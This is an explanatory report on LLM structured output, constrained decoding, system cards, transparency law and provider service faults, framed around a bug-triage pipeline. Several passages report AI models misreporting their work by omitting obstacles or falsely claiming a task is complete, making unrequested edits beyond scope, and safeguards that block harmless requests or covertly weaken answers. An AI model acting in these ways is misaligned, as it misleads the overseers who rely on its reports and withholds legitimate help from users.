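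| Framework | Function calls | 10 to 30 fields | 100 to 500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |
| Google Gemini | 86% | 7% | under 1% |

Some of the people who created the benchmark also develop Guidance. The commercial services ran their own models, so their rows aren't directly comparable with the others. The low scores have different causes. Outlines often ran out of time. OpenAI immediately rejected most of the large schemas, but in every collection its output was valid for at least 92% of the schemas it accepted. XGrammar accepted 69% of the largest schemas in the table and produced valid output for only 28%.

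An engine that rejects a schema rule it can't enforce is easier to deal with than one that accepts the rule and ignores it, because the developer sees the error while writing the schema instead of finding it later in somebody's data. Geng and colleagues checked for ignored rules with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar let invalid data through at least once in 38 of them, and Guidance did so in one. The opposite fault, in which an engine blocks values that the schema permits, is harder to notice because the output still passes validation. For example, if an engine wrongly blocked the value "trivial", the team would never see a bug labelled trivial.

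Lee and colleagues used the same schemas to argue that validation with retries is the better method. GPT-5 nano's coverage was 50% with its provider's constrained decoding and 94% with a validator's error messages. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 78% and 98%. According to the abstract of *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, validation with retries typically adds one to three seconds per schema.

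Lee and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the limits of grammars. Some rules make one field depend on another, for example "if the severity is critical, the record must name a version". Others require unlimited memory. In a case study published by the JSON Schema project, the software company .txt points out that a list without duplicates is hard to enforce because the engine has to remember every earlier item. A validator can check such rules easily because it sees the finished record. Lee and colleagues also count minimum and maximum values among the rules a grammar cannot enforce, but OpenAI and Google now support both, so some of the gap is due to unfinished engineering.

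Support has grown quickly. On schemas with 10 to 30 fields, OpenAI's constrained output rose from 29% in the benchmark by Geng and colleagues to 74% in the later study, and Google's rose from 7% to 89%. The two studies tested different models, but a change this large probably reflects wider support for JSON Schema.

The 50% figure is a poor guide for a team with a simple schema. The benchmark counts every schema equally, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, and many are huge configuration files that nobody would ask a model to fill in. On function-call schemas, which are much closer to the bug record, constrained decoding covered 97% for both models and retries about 99%. Retries are the better choice for a large schema with unusual rules, if the model is good and a few seconds' delay doesn't matter. For a small schema, constrained decoding gives a valid record on the first attempt, even from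 a weak model.

A team can also combine the two by constraining the model with a simplified schema and then validating the result against the full one. Anthropic's Python library does this for developers by rewriting the schema before sending it and then validating the response.

### Failures that remain

Truncation can still leave the program with an invalid record. Developers limit how many tokens an answer may use, and a model that reaches the limit stops mid-record, perhaps at `{"component":"export","seve`. The record is incomplete even though every token was valid. OpenAI and Anthropic both return a code that indicates why the model stopped, and the program should check it before using the record.

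A model may also refuse a request, and the refusal doesn't have to follow the schema. For example, it might decline to process a bug report that describes a security hole and includes code that exploits it. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field. Anthropic marks them with a specific stop reason but returns the same status code as for a successful request, so a program that checks only the status code will miss them.

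Anthropic also warns that the capitalisation of a listed value may change, typically after a space. If the spreadsheet team renamed a component "Cloud sync", the record might contain "Cloud Sync" with no error reported, and a program that checks for an exact match would not find one.

Constraints can force a model to give an answer even when none of the allowed answers fits. If someone uses the bug form to write "I love the new icons!", the model still has to name one of four components. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that even with suitable input, small models still make errors of meaning after the format errors are gone.

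Finally, a schema change can break programs that read the records. If the team adds "printing" to the components, the model will start to return it, and its output will pass every validity check. But the program that assigns bugs to developers may still handle only four components, and may crash or silently drop the fifth.

### Writing and changing schemas

Several practical rules follow from these limits:

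- Keep the schema small and flat. Databricks warns that deep nesting lowers the quality of the output.
- Make fields required where possible. OpenAI insists on it, and Anthropic estimates that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar.
- Add "unknown" to a list of values if the input may not contain the answer. On Anthropic's service this is also cheaper than allowing null, since fields with alternative types are especially slow to prepare.
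- Use short lower-case values, and ignore capitalisation when comparing them.
- Give fields clear names and descriptions. The model writes each name before its value, so the wording can influence the value, as *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* points out.
- Don't rely on the order of fields unless all are required. Anthropic's service moves optional ones to the end.
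- Validate every record with an ordinary library, even when the provider guarantees the format, and put any rules that the engine can't enforce there.

The schema and the program's own data types describe the same record, so they need to change together. OpenAI recommends generating one from the other, or adding an automatic check that warns when somebody edits either. *LLM Structured Output Validation in Python That Holds Up* describes tools that let a team review schema changes like code changes. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends recording how often the output is valid on the first attempt and running automatic tests with many unusual schemas. A sudden fall in first-attempt validity could alert the team to a change by the provider.

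The order of release also matters. To add "printing", the team should first update every program that reads the records to accept the new value, and only then change the schema it sends to the model. To remove a value, the team should change the model's schema first and let the programs keep accepting the old value until they have processed all the old records.

A new field needs the same care, even if no existing program uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic require schemas to forbid extra fields, so a downstream program that validates records against an old copy of the schema will reject every record with the new field. Downstream programs could instead use a looser copy that allows unfamiliar fields. The pipeline's code, not the model, should also add a version number to each record, so that a program reading last year's bugs can look up which list of components applied.

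## Does a valid format make the content correct, or harm it?

Once every record matches the schema, the remaining errors are wrong values, which a validator can't detect. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measures how common they are by giving 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and comparing each record with a reference answer. The texts were 5,000 sets of encyclopedia passages, 209 scanned documents converted to text, and 115 meeting transcripts. Value accuracy is the share of the reference's values that a model reproduced exactly. The table shows the model with the highest value accuracy for each kind of text.

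| Source | Best model | Records matching the schema | Value accuracy | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Image transcripts | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 83.7% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 46.4% |

On text, GPT-5.4 matched the schema in 99.97% of records, but no model got more than 53% of records entirely right. A record that fails the schema scores zero on all its values, which explains a little of the poor result on meetings, but most of it is due to wrong values. Qwen3-30B matched the schema for 99% of the meetings and got only 20% of the values right. In one meeting about a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", a model returned "25 to 35", an error that checking the format would not reveal.

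Exact matching makes the models look worse than they are. "United States" scores zero if the reference has "American", and so does a correct list in a different order. Partial credit for shared words, shown in the last column, nearly doubles the score on meetings. Singh and colleagues also switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it. The models they tested are older than today's leading ones, which would probably score higher with reasoning on. The ranking includes their company's own model, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall.

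Enforcing the schema made little difference to the accuracy of the values. When three of the models processed the meeting transcripts with their provider's constrained decoding, accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

Constraints can correct a value when only its type is wrong. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, two small models wrote receipt prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Constraints raised their score on that task from zero to 100%. But when asked to search the web and then send an email, the smallest model requested only the search, with or without constraints, because the schema accepted a single request. Another model requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

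### Evidence that constraints make answers worse

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started much of the debate about whether a required format harms reasoning. It tested five models, all now outdated, on school mathematics problems and simple puzzles, such as joining the last letters of four names. The models usually did best in free text and worst in JSON mode. One cause was the order of the fields. On the last-letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it gave its answer before writing any reasoning. On classification tasks, which are closer to the bug record, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better.

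In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a user's own device. On five kinds of artificial task, constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, while the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Most of the lost answers had been unusable because they were in the wrong format, so the share of outputs that were both correct and usable barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%. But the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, and later software accepts these outputs without raising an error.

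Ray also had one of these models turn 200 requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid both with and without constraints, but adding constraints lowered the share with correct details from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly every failure was a wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, reports that a much larger open model, Hermes 4 405B, got 92.5% of records right on the first attempt without constraints but only 35.0% with them. Still with constraints, it reached 100% after up to three retries with error messages. The test had only four tasks, each run ten times at temperature 0, so the percentages come from very few distinct problems. Constraints hardly changed the scores of most of the 21 models, and raised one small model's score from 0% to 75%.

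Training may explain some of these differences. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared 11 models and found that those trained to follow instructions often did worse at generating text when their output format was constrained, but did about as well on classification. Base models, which lack that training, often improved.

### Is the mask to blame?

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that most of the reported losses come from comparing runs with different prompts or output formats. Kurt, writing for .txt, a company that sells structured generation, had already criticised Tam and colleagues' comparisons in *Say What You Mean*. Nguyen and colleagues add a proof that masking alone can't lower accuracy if the comparison is fair.

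Suppose the correct answer is a sequence of *T* tokens that the schema allows. Without constraints, the chance of producing it is the product of its tokens' probabilities, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ, with the last factor belonging to token *T*. Masking divides each probability by *Z*, the total probability of the tokens allowed at that step. The chance of the correct answer therefore becomes

*P*(masked) = *P*(free) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ).

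Each *Z* is at most 1, so the chance of a correct answer is at least as high with masking as without. It is higher if the mask blocks any token that the model might have picked on the way to the correct answer. The proof requires the same prompt, the same required format and the same reasoning before the answer in both runs. A correct answer in the wrong format counts as a failure.

This makes the calendar result puzzling. All 200 unconstrained entries matched the schema, so a mask that blocked only invalid entries should have changed almost nothing. Something else must have differed between the runs. The engine may have enforced a field order or spacing that a validator ignores.

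Nguyen and colleagues tested their argument on open models with up to 32 billion parameters. With the prompt and format held fixed, adding constraints almost always maintained or improved accuracy. The largest gain from restricting the answers themselves was 17.4 points, for Llama 3 8B on the last-letter puzzle. The schema required exactly four letters, which corrected answers such as "h e n e" and "oya" (for "oyaa"). An ordinary program could have removed the spaces afterwards, but couldn't have restored the missing letter.

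Some of the other reported gains are due in large part to strict scoring. On school mathematics, Gemma 2 9B's score in JSON rose from 0% to 86.7% when its output was constrained. Only 0.2% of its unconstrained answers had passed the parser, which rejected even valid JSON if it was wrapped in code-block markers. Most production software would strip those markers.

The same experiments confirm that accuracy can depend heavily on where a model reasons. With constraints on, Llama 3 8B solved 71.0% of the last-letter puzzles when it reasoned in plain text and then wrote a JSON answer, but 2.0% when it had to reason inside the JSON. The gap varied widely between models, even between two that are newer than Llama 3. Qwen3.5 9B scored 92.8% with plain-text reasoning and 88.9% with reasoning inside the JSON, while SmolLM3 3B scored 63.4% and 0.2%.

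In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two possible causes separately. Across six open models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing the format with a mask lowered it by another 1.6. They attribute this to format requests changing how much a model writes. Formatted answers were usually shorter than free ones, typically by about 160 tokens, and correct answers turned into wrong ones most often when the length changed most.

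Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when asked for a format. But when a grammar forced one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, to write in XML, a tag-based text format, its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON caused no such problem. These results don't contradict the proof, because Lee and colleagues also gave credit for correct answers in the wrong format.

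The size of the schema also matters. Lee and colleagues found no loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, but in *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), the model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Fan's prompt asked the model for a much more elaborate record that restated the problem, listed the known values and verified each step. Many answers ran out of tokens before they were complete. When Fan asked for the same details in ordinary prose, accuracy was 80.7%, so the length of the instructions accounts for only part of the loss.

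Truncation wasn't the whole cause either. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even when Fan gave it four times as many tokens and no answer was cut off. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, lost nothing on the same problems. On harder competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, but a net difference of seven answers out of 133 is weak evidence that leading models also lose accuracy. A small record like the spreadsheet team's is unlikely to reduce a strong model's accuracy much.

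### How masking can favour the wrong answer

The proof compares masking with a single unconstrained attempt. A program that discards invalid records and tries again can do far better than masking.

Suppose the model is filling in the component for the export report, and there are two possible beginnings:

- **A:** the token "s", with a probability of 90%. The model nearly always continues to "saving", which is not on the list. Only 1% of the time does it continue to "sync", which is.
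- **B:** the token "export", with a probability of 10%. This is always valid.

The mask blocks nothing at the first step, because "s" could still become "sync", so A keeps its 90%. At the next step, the mask blocks "saving" and forces the model to finish with "sync". Without the mask, the model produces a valid A only 0.9% of the time (90% × 1%) and a valid B 10% of the time, so about 92% of valid attempts (10/10.9) are "export".

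| Method | "sync" | "export" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One free attempt | 0.9% | 10% | 89.1% |
| Masking | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Discarding invalid answers and retrying | 8% | 92% | 0% |

The right answer is "export". Masking returns it 10% of the time, no less often than a single unconstrained attempt, as the proof requires. Retrying returns it 92% of the time but takes about nine attempts on average. If the right answer had been "sync", masking would have been right 90% of the time and retrying 8%. Retrying is better when the model's relative probabilities for complete, valid answers are a good guide to the truth. Masking can return answers in different proportions, as it does here.

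An invalid answer can also show the team that the list of components doesn't cover what users are describing. They would notice this if the model returned "saving", but not if it returned "sync", which is valid but wrong.

At temperature 0, masking would return "sync" every time. Retrying the same prompt would also fail, because the model would keep writing "saving" unless small differences in arithmetic changed its choice. The program would need to raise the temperature or add an error message to the prompt. Even with random sampling, the number of attempts has no guaranteed limit, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out.

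*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the underlying problem to the way masking commits to a beginning even if its most likely continuations are errors. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. If the model gives every string the same probability, each of the 17 valid strings should come out 1/17 of the time. But masking leaves the first digit at 50–50, and 00000 is the only valid string that begins with 0, so it comes out half the time.

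*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the exact correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to produce a valid output after that token. In the component example, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for B. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives B a probability of 92%, the same as retrying.

Most real grammars have too many continuations to calculate that chance exactly, so Özgü and colleagues built a tool called SHIM that estimates it. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 unconstrained outputs, record which ones are valid, and train a small model to predict validity from the next token and the engine's current position in the grammar. In tests on logical formulas and database queries, SHIM's outputs diverged from the exact distribution four to five times less than masking's did, on a standard measure. Generation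 took at most 1.25 times as long as with ordinary masking.

The spreadsheet team may not need such a tool. If every label were a single token, the first token would show whether the label was valid, and masking and retrying would give the same probabilities. The problem arises only when a permitted value and an invalid one the model is likely to write begin with the same token. Listing the four components in the prompt should help, because it makes the model less likely to start writing "saving".

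### Getting correct values into a valid record

If a value requires reasoning, the model should reason before it fills in the field. The simplest way is to put a required "reason" field first in the schema. For the export report, the model might write "The program closes during export and the file is empty, so the user may lose work" before it gives the component and severity. The service has to keep the fields in that order, and Google said in November 2025 that it had improved how its service does this.

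Reasoning outside the record is often better still, especially for weaker models. The program can make two calls, one to answer in plain text and one to convert the answer to JSON. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Fan found that reasoning first and formatting afterwards recovered 80% to 87% of the accuracy that two weaker models had lost. The second call adds delay and roughly doubles the number of tokens, and the model can make a mistake when converting the answer.

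A model with a separate thinking phase can reason freely and then format its answer in one call. Thinking improved results in 43 of the 72 comparisons but worsened them in 11, so the team should test thinking on its own reports. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes another single-call method, in which the model writes freely until it produces a particular token and the constraints apply only after that.

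Settings that force a model to call a tool immediately can also reduce accuracy. When Fan required GPT-4o mini to submit its answers this way, the model usually wrote only the tool's arguments, with no reasoning before them. Its accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 60% to 10%.

The schema also has to allow the correct answer, so the list of components should include "unknown" for when a report doesn't identify the component. The team should then count how often the model returns "unknown" for reports that do identify it, since the model could overuse that option.

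The choice of permitted words also affects accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but allowed only alternatives such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", and the accuracy of Qwen3.5 4B fell from 94.6% to 85.8%. If the team's database stores severities as codes, it is safer to let the model write "critical" and have a conventional program convert that word to its code.

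Finally, the program should check values against the source wherever it can. Suppose the team adds one field for the number of rows at which the fault appears and another for the words in the report that support it. An ordinary text search can confirm that the quoted words are in the report and contain the number. This would catch the error if the model changed 1,000 rows to 10,000, but it would miss a real quotation put in the wrong field, such as a row count taken from a sentence about a file that exported correctly.

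A text search can't check severity, because the report may never use the word "critical". For such judgments, the team can compare the model's values with developers' labels on a sample of reports. Ray recommends reporting the rate of valid but wrong records separately from the rate of valid ones. Otherwise, a change that turns unreadable records into valid but wrong ones will look like an improvement.

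## What do developers disclose about a model's abilities, and what should an engineer record?

The spreadsheet team has to choose a model before it can measure error rates on its own bug reports, and at that point most of what it can learn comes from the developer. Developers publish their test results, known limits and safeguards in a document called a system card, or a model card if it is shorter.

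### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every trained model to come with a page or two describing its intended and out-of-scope uses, what data its developers tested it on, and how they estimated the uncertainty of the results. Developers would also report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a high error rate for some groups. The paper's two examples were a program that detected smiles in photographs and one that scored comments for toxicity.

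Each of those programs did one job, so a short card could cover it. A general model can sort bug reports, write patches and answer medical questions, and no developer can test every use. Cards have also grown because developers now test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Its chapter on ordinary capabilities, where an engineer would look to see how well the model writes code, comes after some 165 pages on biological and cyber risks, safeguards, alignment and other subjects. The first nine chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are mostly about safety too.

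### What the cards tell an engineer

Both cards date from September 2026, and both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI documented GPT-6.2 in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The September cards still show what each company thinks an outsider needs to know.

Unless it notes otherwise, Anthropic averages each capability score over five trials, with default sampling settings and the maximum "effort", a setting that controls how much the model reasons. A team that keeps the default effort may therefore be using a different configuration from the one Anthropic tested. On Fable 5.2, for example, the default is "high", which is below the maximum, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

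Anthropic gives much more detail for some tests, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of 66 difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Anthropic ran each task 15 times with Fable 5.1, which succeeded in 55.8% of the 990 trials. Anthropic also reports a standard error of about 2 percentage points or less and names the harness it used, a stripped-down mode of its own Claude Code.

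Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on the same tasks. It is the same model as Fable but has fewer safeguards, and it is available only to vetted organisations. Fable's safeguards sometimes block harmless requests, which is a likely reason for the gap. A team that can buy only Fable should plan with Fable's lower score.

The most useful passages for the bug pipeline are the notes on why the model lost points. FrontierCode is a set of 150 coding tasks whose grader rejects any change outside the scope of the request. Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. With more effort it solved more tasks correctly, but it also made small unrequested changes, such as editing a documentation page. Telling it to be brief reduced these changes. On another coding test, DeepSWE, some of its solutions failed because they checked inputs more strictly than the hidden tests expected. The spreadsheet team could reasonably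 expect extra edits in a patch for the export fault and could try medium effort first.

OpenAI's card is less useful for predicting how often a patch will work. It reports 95% confidence intervals for some tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. But its main safety benchmarks consist of conversations that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI also ran these benchmarks without the safeguards used in its products.

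In its summary of the newer card, OpenAI reports that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A patch-writing agent that does this might say it had fixed the export fault without mentioning that it never managed to run the test with 1,001 rows. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are less likely than earlier Claude models to claim falsely that they have completed a task. With either company's models, the harness's log is better evidence of what the agent did than the agent's closing message.

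Google's cards have a narrower stated purpose, which is to give "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). A few months earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) had added more about training data, distribution and intended uses. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index page, lists when each card was last published or updated. For example, the card for Gemini 4 Argon changed on 13 October 2026.

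Launch announcements often state a model's intended uses more directly than the cards do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. According to TrustList, Anthropic presents Fable 5.2 as a model for ambitious, open-ended technical tasks and recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most coding. This advice helps a team draw up a shortlist, but it is also marketing, and it doesn't show how often a model would call a crash "trivial".

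Published figures can change. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. Anthropic made a smaller correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which had named the wrong effort level for the model's best result on one benchmark. OpenAI also warns that the scores it prints for older models may come from later versions of those models. A team that bases a decision on a card should save a copy with its date.

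### How much developers leave out

Researchers have scored companies on openness since October 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a project that began with 100 yes-or-no indicators on topics such as the data, labour and computing power behind a model. For the first edition, the researchers compiled public information on 10 companies, scored it, and let the companies contest the results before publication. For the second, 14 companies reported on themselves, and some disclosed information they had not published before.

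The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used new indicators and included new companies, which may explain part of the fall, so the years are not strictly comparable. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and who uses the models after release and with what effects.

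The index measures disclosure, not quality, so IBM's score of 95 is no evidence that its models sort bug reports well. The lack of disclosure about use after release matters most to an engineer. A developer that serves a billion requests could learn a great deal about how often its model fails at common tasks, but little of that information reaches its customers.

### What the law requires

The European Union requires model developers to provide documentation to companies that build on their models, while recent American state laws mainly concern catastrophic risks.

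Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give any company that plans to build a model into its own AI system enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. An annex to the Act sets a minimum, which includes the intended tasks, the rules on acceptable use, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the architecture and number of parameters, instructions for integration, and information about training data. Developers may protect trade secrets. They must also keep a fuller technical file, which the EU's AI Office can ask to see.

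Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter includes a standard documentation form, and developers who sign the code promise to answer further requests from companies that build on their models, normally within 14 days. A team in Europe can therefore ask for information that is not on the public card. But the annex does not mention error rates, the number of trials behind a score, or notice of changes to the serving software.

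California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer of a frontier model to publish a short report at release, listing the model's intended uses, supported languages, types of output and restrictions. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

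An incident in this sense is something like a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. A model writing worse code for a month would not normally qualify, so customers depend on the provider to volunteer that information.

### How a service changes under its users

A name such as OpenAI's "chat-latest" is an alias, which the company can point to a new model at any time. A snapshot stays the same until the company retires it, so a production pipeline should request a snapshot and change models only when the team decides to.

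That works only until the developer retires the model. TrustList reports that Anthropic has said it will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, so the spreadsheet team has about a year before it may have to test a successor. Switching may also require changes to the program. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) notes that the new model handles a top-level field for instructions differently and needs OpenAI's newer interface for tool calls. A team that changed only the model's name in its program might blame the model for errors caused by the interface.

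A model can also become unavailable without notice. Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended access on 12 June, following a US government export-control directive. Specifying a snapshot by name doesn't prevent this. A team whose software must keep running should keep an already tested backup model from another company.

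The original Fable 5 card, which a commenter quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* thread, described safeguards, not visible to the user, that made the model less effective at helping to develop competing models. An engineer working on software for training across many machines, for example, could have received deliberately weaker answers and taken them for the model's best. Anthropic soon revised the card, and the new version describes a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model instead. A program should therefore store the model name returned with each response, where the service returns one, as well as the name it requested.

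### Three faults in one month

The software that serves a model can develop faults even when the model itself stays the same. Anthropic described this in detail in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), after users had complained for weeks that Claude had become worse.

The first fault began on 5 August 2025, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

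On 25 August Anthropic introduced two more faults. One was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault came from rounding. To save time, the server first used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. Some parts of the program used 16-bit arithmetic and others used 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. A new version of the token-picking code exposed a bug in the compiler for the TPU chips, and the approximate method sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and later switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

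Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and may still pass a test that scores only the final result. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on its live systems.

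The spreadsheet team could easily have missed all this. With 200 reports a week, a 0.8% routing error would have affected only one or two a week. The stray characters would have been obvious in free text, but constrained decoding would have blocked them in the bug record, and the software would have returned one of the permitted labels instead. The only sign might have been a few more wrong components than usual.

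### Why developers withhold detail

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, architecture, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Similar omissions are now common. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed.

Competition is a serious reason to keep training methods secret, since a rival could copy them. IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial company can disclose far more, though IBM has less to lose because it does not sell one of the leading models. But competition is little reason to withhold the details an engineer most needs, such as the number of trials behind a score, the effort setting, or the dates of a routing error. A rival could learn almost nothing from them about how to build a model.

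The security argument is strongest for safeguards, because an exact description of what a filter blocks would help people get past it. But a developer can disclose that a filter has acted without explaining how it works. Anthropic's revision of the Fable 5 safeguard moved toward this kind of disclosure. California's law similarly lets developers remove passages from safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but requires them to describe what kind of material they removed and why.

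Developers also keep test questions private so that models cannot learn the answers in training, but outsiders then can't check whether the questions were fair or the grading was correct. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing the method, the settings and a few sample questions, and by letting an outside group run the full test. Even then, the score may not predict results on other work.

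### A record for the bug pipeline

The spreadsheet team can't get an error rate for its own reports from any card, so it has to measure one and record exactly what it measured. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting every failure rate with a versioned description of the test, because results vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty, the software environment and the grader. The table shows an example record with invented figures.

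| | Classifying a report | Writing a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | claude-fable-5-2, low effort | claude-fable-5-2, medium effort |
| Prompt | Triage prompt 14, schema 3 | Patch prompt 9 |
| Harness and tools | One call, no tools | Harness 2.3; search, edit, run tests; no internet |
| Task type | English reports about the desktop program | Old faults in export and editor |
| Success means | Component matches the one developers fixed | Fault gone, all tests pass, no unrelated files changed |
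| Trials | 200 reports, 5 trials each | 50 faults, 4 trials each |
| Pass rate | 93% | 70% |
| 95% interval | 90% to 96% | 59% to 81% |
| Right in every trial | 180 of 200 reports | 25 of 50 faults |
| Known failures | Pasted error logs | Unrequested edits to documentation; faults that depend on timing |
| Tested on | 1 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The intervals treat each report or fault as one unit, since five trials on the same report give the team less information than single trials on five different ones. The row for "right in every trial" shows how often the model was consistently right, which the pass rate does not. Suppose that, of the 20 reports the model did not always classify correctly, ten were right in three trials out of five and ten were wrong every time. The team could run the first ten several times and compare the answers, but repetition would not help with the others.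 The team should not replace any of these figures with the model's stated confidence, which may not match its success rate.

The record also needs a list of changes that make it out of date:

- **Model, snapshot or effort setting:** repeat both tests in full. The same applies if responses start to name a different model from the one the team requested.
- **Prompt or schema:** repeat the test for that step. If it is the classification step, also run a sample through the whole pipeline, because the patch-writing agent reads the record.
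- **Harness, tools or permissions:** repeat the patch test. Access to the internet, for example, could let the agent find the published fix for an old fault.
- **Incoming reports:** label a new sample when the reports change, such as when users of a new phone app start to send them.
- **No known change:** run a small fixed set of reports every night and count the corrections that developers make in live use.

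The nightly set would probably reveal a severe fault in the provider's service, but not one that affected 0.8% of requests. For a fault that small, the team depends on its logs. Pan and colleagues recommend that an agent's log link each task to the system's configuration, the tools it used, the permissions it checked and any human intervention. If the provider announces months later that its servers were faulty between two dates, the team can find and recheck every record and patch from that period.

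## How well does a published benchmark score predict results on one's own work?

The spreadsheet team has resources to test only a few models on its own faults. It can use benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with a fixed method of grading, to choose which ones. Like any test of an agent, a coding benchmark measures the model and its harness together, and the score also depends on the machines and the set of tasks. A change to any of these can move the score by more than the gap between two leading models.

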